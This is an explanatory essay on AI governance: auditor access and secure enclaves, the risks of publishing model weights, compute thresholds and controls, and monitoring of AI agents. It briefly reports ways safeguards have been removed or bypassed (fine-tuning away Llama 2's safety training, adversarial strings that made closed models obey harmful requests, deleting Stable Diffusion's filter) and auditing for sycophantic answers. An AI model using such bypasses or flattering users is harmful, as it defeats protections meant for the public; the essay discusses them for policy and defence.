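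Auditors who can look inside a model have better tools. They can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the model, and use this to search for prompts that make it misbehave. Some of these prompts look like gibberish that a human tester would be very unlikely to type. Auditors can also fine-tune the model (train it further on a few examples) to bring out dangerous abilities that its safety training has hidden.

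Casper and colleagues also give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model flatters users by changing its answers to suit their politics. If the auditor can only ask the model questions, they have to collect examples and look for a pattern. Access to the model's internal activity lets them check whether the user's claim to be liberal or conservative is detectable there. If it isn't, the model has no basis for that kind of flattery. Other problems lie outside the model, in its training data or the developer's methods, and auditors need documents and data to investigate them.

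*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access, which lets auditors only query a system, as the minimum for an informative audit. This is partly because such access shows how the system behaves in practice and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The position is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view, since a minimum need not be enough for a rigorous audit. It is also compatible with Bluemke's work, because the March 2023 paper claimed only that controlled access may serve some kinds of scrutiny, and the ASPIRE paper calls for access to fine-tuning, internal activity and models without safeguards. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, independent auditors typically get only the interfaces open to the public, which is less than Casper and colleagues or the ASPIRE paper call for.

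Enclaves could answer much of the objection. Casper and colleagues themselves propose letting auditors run any analysis on a model without being able to copy its weights. An enclave is one way to do this, because the approved code could record the model's internal activity as well as query it, or fine-tune a temporary copy that disappears when the enclave shuts down. Companies would then have less reason to refuse deeper access for fear of losing their weights. The trials so far have not tested any of this.

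Deeper access also makes results harder to release safely. Casper and colleagues warn that some internal measurements could let an auditor reconstruct parts of the model. A company would have a legitimate reason to withhold these measurements, but could use the same reason as an excuse to withhold anything embarrassing. The researchers therefore suggest a process for settling such disputes.

Approval is also slow. ASPIRE calls for a searching attitude, which means trying something, seeing what happens and trying something else. If each attempt took as long to approve as the 2024 test, 100 attempts would take about 45 hours of joint meetings. Auditors could work more freely in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites, but they would have to travel there. Auditors also can't learn how a developer trained a model from an enclave that contains only the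 model. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes a partial remedy, a demonstration with the research group EleutherAI in which outsiders queried a non-public training dataset.

Finally, the company must agree to take part. Beers and Toner describe projects in which model owners could refuse any question, and they want legislation to compel cooperation with important research. By September 2026, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), key AI companies had committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations.

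### How far to trust the hardware

An enclave's guarantees depend on secret numbers that the manufacturer builds into each chip. Anyone who obtained them could fake the signed report that both sides rely on. Users also have to trust the chip's lowest layer of software, which the manufacturer keeps closed. Researchers have broken earlier enclaves by measuring traces that a calculation leaves in the hardware, or by deliberately causing faults. Manufacturers have fixed many such flaws, but their record gives little reason to think they have found them all. Larger models will add to the risk. The 2026 pilot used a single graphics chip, but the largest models need many, and the timing of messages between them could reveal information about the model.

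If an enclave fails, the damage depends partly on who runs it. If the company runs it in its own data centre, the company keeps control of its weights, but the auditor's questions are exposed to the company, which should not see them. If the auditor or a third party runs it, the weights are at risk instead. Companies will probably insist on running the enclave themselves, because an auditor can usually write new questions but a company can't recall leaked weights. This is tolerable for most tests, especially if a contract also forbids the company to look at the questions. It is a poor arrangement for a government whose questions contain secrets about biological weapons, because those secrets can't be replaced.

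## Group reports on open models and computing power, 2023 to 2024

While at GovAI, Bluemke also contributed to three collective works with other lead authors. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), led by Elizabeth Seger, examines whether companies should publish their most capable models. It cautions that its 22 authors do not all endorse every claim. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), with Girish Sastry and Lennart Heim as its first two authors, gives the same warning about its 19 authors and lists them in roughly descending order of contribution. Bluemke is 12th and is not one of the eight primary authors. The third work is a paper on AI agents led by Alan Chan.

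### Publishing the weights

Structured access works only while a company keeps its model's weights private. Many developers instead let anyone download them. Seger and colleagues call this open-sourcing and argue that it has so far done more good than harm for most software and AI. But they expected some models soon that might help people make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and they say developers should not open-source those, at least initially.

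Their main reason is that people can remove a model's safeguards once it is released. Some safeguards are separate programs that check a model's answers, and people who run the model themselves can leave them out. Deleting one line of code removes the filter from the image generator Stable Diffusion. Other safeguards come from training, but more training can undo them. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one graphics chip and $200.

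Published weights can also help people attack other models. Researchers used two open models to calculate strings of characters that make a model obey harmful requests. The strings also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights were secret.

A developer who discovers a problem after release can publish a corrected version, but can't recall the old copies or make anyone install the new one. Users of ordinary software usually want security updates because the flaws put them at risk. But a safety update to an AI model often removes something the model could do, so people who want that ability will keep the old version. Partly for this reason, Seger and colleagues doubt that openness helps defenders of AI systems as much as it helps defenders of ordinary software, though they call this conclusion tentative.

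Misuse doesn't require much equipment either. The paper estimates that the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, but anyone could run it on two rented chips for about $4 an hour.

The report lists three benefits of openness: outsiders can evaluate models, progress is faster, and control is less concentrated. People who build products on a model benefit most, because they can test and adapt it themselves. Researchers who study a model's inner workings need nearly full access. Openness has a weaker effect on control, because few organisations can afford to train a leading model and the original developer can absorb other people's improvements into its own products. Publishing a model also gives the general public little say over how governments and companies manage AI.

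Seger and colleagues propose other ways to get some of these benefits. A developer could release larger and larger versions through an interface and watch how people misuse each one. If it had to keep adding safeguards, that would be a good reason not to publish the weights. Vetted researchers could have deeper access, and the public could earn rewards for reporting flaws. When OpenAI tried such rewards, it received more than 1,500 submissions but learned of few problems that its own testers had missed.

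These alternatives leave the developer in charge of who gets access, so the report suggests that an independent body could decide on researchers' requests. Vetting also fails if one recipient leaks the weights. Meta gave researchers access to its first LLaMA model case by case, and someone leaked it online a week later.

### How much risk does a model add?

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, agree that developers cannot take back published weights, but argue that anyone who claims an open model is dangerous must show its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that from closed models and existing technology such as web search. For example, an open language model may give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but this matters less if the same information is already on the internet.

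Their framework asks six things about each threat:

1. Who would misuse the model, and how?
2. How large is the risk without open models?
3. What defences already exist?
4. What evidence is there that open models add to the risk?
5. How easily could people defend against the added risk?
6. What assumptions and uncertainties does the analysis involve?

They applied the framework to seven studies and found six incomplete, including Seger and colleagues' analysis of cyberattacks. The incomplete studies were not necessarily wrong, but they did not by themselves show an increase in risk.

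Kapoor and colleagues examined two threats in detail. They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use AI too. They judged the added risk from fake sexual images to be considerable. People had adapted open image models to depict particular individuals, and many of the models ran on a laptop or phone. It was too late to stop the general models from spreading, so they recommended acting against the adapted versions and the distribution of the images.

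The comparison works well for a model that resembles others already available, but less well for a long series of releases, because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Ten releases that each add a little risk could together add a lot. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework leaves out unknown threats and does not weigh risks against benefits.

The two groups disagree partly because they were considering different models. Seger and colleagues were worried about future systems, for which nobody could yet have the evidence that Kapoor and colleagues wanted. The caution of Seger and colleagues is most persuasive for a model with a dangerous capability that no available model has, and less persuasive for one that only matches existing models, because a developer can't reverse a mistaken release.

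The open-weight models of 2025 and 2026 partly support each side. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites as an example DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose weights a Chinese company published in January 2025. If users can still bypass such a model's safeguards with prompts, its better reasoning makes misuse more practical, and additional training can weaken the safeguards further. This supports the earlier warning about how safeguards fail, but it is not evidence that anyone used R1 in an attack.

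According to the same framework, most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with a baseline, which was the central complaint of Kapoor and colleagues. Their finding on software flaws needs updating, because AI has become much better at detecting such flaws since 2024. R1 also shows that restraint by individual companies or countries has limits, because a developer that withholds its weights cannot stop a foreign competitor from publishing a similar model.

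### Why chips are easier to control

Data, algorithms and weights are hard to control because of the copy problem, which Sastry and colleagues cite from the 2020 structured transparency paper. They focus instead on compute, the computing power (chiefly specialised chips) used to train and run AI models, which nobody can easily duplicate. They identify four properties that make compute governable and acknowledge a difficulty with each.

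| Property | Why compute has it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable | A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts | Satellite images can show a data centre but not what it is computing |
| Excludable | Two users can't use the same capacity at once, and whoever holds a chip can disconnect others | People can smuggle chips or rent them from abroad |
| Quantifiable | Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed | The amount of compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do |
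| Concentrated supply chain | One company, ASML, makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, makes most of those chips | Export controls encourage countries to build their own supply chains |

The report argues that these properties could let governments see who is developing advanced AI, influence how compute is allocated, and enforce rules more effectively. Its authors disagree about which of the possible mechanisms, if any, would be desirable.

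Under an international chip registry, each advanced AI chip would carry a unique identifier, and manufacturers and sellers would report every transfer. Auditors could then look for missing chips and work out who had enough of them to train a leading model. Nobody had settled how to attach an identifier cheaply without damaging the chip. A registry would show only where the chips are, so regulators would need other methods to learn how they are being used. The registry remains a proposal, but in May 2025 American legislators introduced a narrower measure, the Chip Security Act, meant to equip exported AI chips with location verification.

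The most common tool for allocating compute is a subsidy that gives academics or public-interest projects access to it. A more drastic option is a compute reserve, in which governments would buy most or all of the newest AI chips at market prices and decide how quickly to release them. In one illustration, officials who thought AI was advancing too fast would fill only half of each order and hold the remaining chips for at least six months. They could meanwhile rent them out for less risky work. The reserve would probably make compute more expensive, its chips would lose value as newer ones appeared, and its managers would have great power over an entire industry.

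The most ambitious enforcement mechanism is shared control over risky training runs. For example, a developer, a regulator and an independent auditor could each hold a secret digital key. The developer would submit a plan for a large training run, and each party would sign it if they approved. The chips would start only after verifying all three signatures. Some nuclear weapons have locks that similarly require more than one authorised person. The arrangement also resembles flow governance, because no single party can change how the chips are used.

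The signatures would prove only that the parties had approved a plan, so the chips would also have to check that the job matched it. The parties would need enough detail to judge the risk, but the developer would want to keep much of it secret. Sastry and colleagues suggest that zero-knowledge proofs might help. They also note that shared control can either spread power or concentrate it, because everyone whose signature is required has a veto. Letting any two of the three parties approve a run would remove the individual vetoes, but the developer would then need to persuade only one of the other two. Sastry and colleagues call the idea speculative and say that only extreme circumstances might justify it.

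Chips can already produce signed reports of the software they are running, as in the August 2026 test of a Google model, but that test used one chip, and its owner cooperated. A regulator enforcing a limit on training would need reliable reports from thousands of chips, possibly from an owner trying to cheat.

### Where a threshold falls

Rules for large training runs need a definition of "large", and governments usually use the number of arithmetic operations. For a typical language model, a good estimate is

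training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, mostly its weights, and tokens are words or pieces of words. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

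6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

This is below the European Union's threshold of 10^25, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" and gives its developer extra duties. The same model would cross the threshold if it were trained on about 24 trillion tokens. At the chip speeds Sastry and colleagues assume, 8,000 H100 chips would take about a month to do the smaller training run.

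The United States set a higher threshold in an executive order of October 2023. Developers had to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Sastry and colleagues estimate that 10^26 operations cost at least $100 million, but their calculation is for a model trained with one-fifth as many. At the same prices, 10^26 operations would cost about $520 million. The higher figure strengthens their argument that the rule would affect only large companies.

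President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California included the 10^26 threshold in a law passed later that year, and the EU's duties for models above 10^25 began to apply in August 2025.

DeepSeek-R1 shows the weakness of such thresholds. The model it was built on uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. R1 gained much of its reasoning ability in later training, which the formula does not count. EU officials can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk only if they notice it.

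### Safeguards and limits

Sastry and colleagues warn that governments could use control over compute to violate privacy, protect powerful companies or entrench authoritarian rule. Records of large computing jobs could reveal personal information and trade secrets, and a regulator that collected them would attract spies. If chips had a remote off switch, hackers could use it to disable important computer systems. The report proposes five safeguards:

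- Exclude consumer chips and small-scale computing. Data-centre AI chips made up roughly one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022.
- Use privacy technology, so that a regulator might learn only whether a computation followed the rules.
- Impose controls in advance only when the possible harm is too great for anyone to compensate afterwards.
- Review thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year.
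- Provide legal protections, such as judicial review, protection for whistleblowers and limits on what regulators can demand.

The proposal for privacy technology cites both the structured transparency paper and the 2023 paper that Bluemke led. It addresses the privacy risk better than the risk of concentrated power, because a regulator that learns only whether a company complied can still write unfair rules. The legal protections matter more against concentrated power, but a later government could repeal them and keep the registry or the off switch.

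Better algorithms also weaken compute controls over time. If the number of operations needed to reach the same performance halved each year, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take 1.25 × 10^24 in three years. Cheaper chips have a similar effect, and developers may learn to spread training across many small data centres that are harder to find. Some specialised models need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train.

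Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will probably continue to need the most compute, so controls can cover new abilities while these still require a lot of it. On this view, the controls give society time, which it should use to prepare defences. Open release could shorten that time considerably. Once a developer publishes the weights, nobody else has to repeat the training, and someone with moderate expertise can run the model on far fewer chips. Sastry and colleagues therefore regard published weights as a serious threat to any system of compute controls.

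### Keeping track of AI agents

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, consider systems that pursue goals with little supervision, for example by booking travel or moving money. Bluemke is seventh of the 12 authors. The paper examines three measures. An agent identifier would let a bank know that it is dealing with an AI agent, and possibly whose it is. Real-time monitoring could pause an unusually large payment until the user confirms it. Activity logs would help investigators trace the cause of any harm. The company running an agent can apply all three, but people can avoid that company by running open models themselves. In that case, cloud providers could require large users to prove they have similar measures, and banks could refuse agents without identifiers. The authors warn that records of what agents do could reveal almost everything about their users,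 and they recommend collecting no more than the risk justifies. According to *Governing AI Agents* (2025), visibility into agents was still limited.
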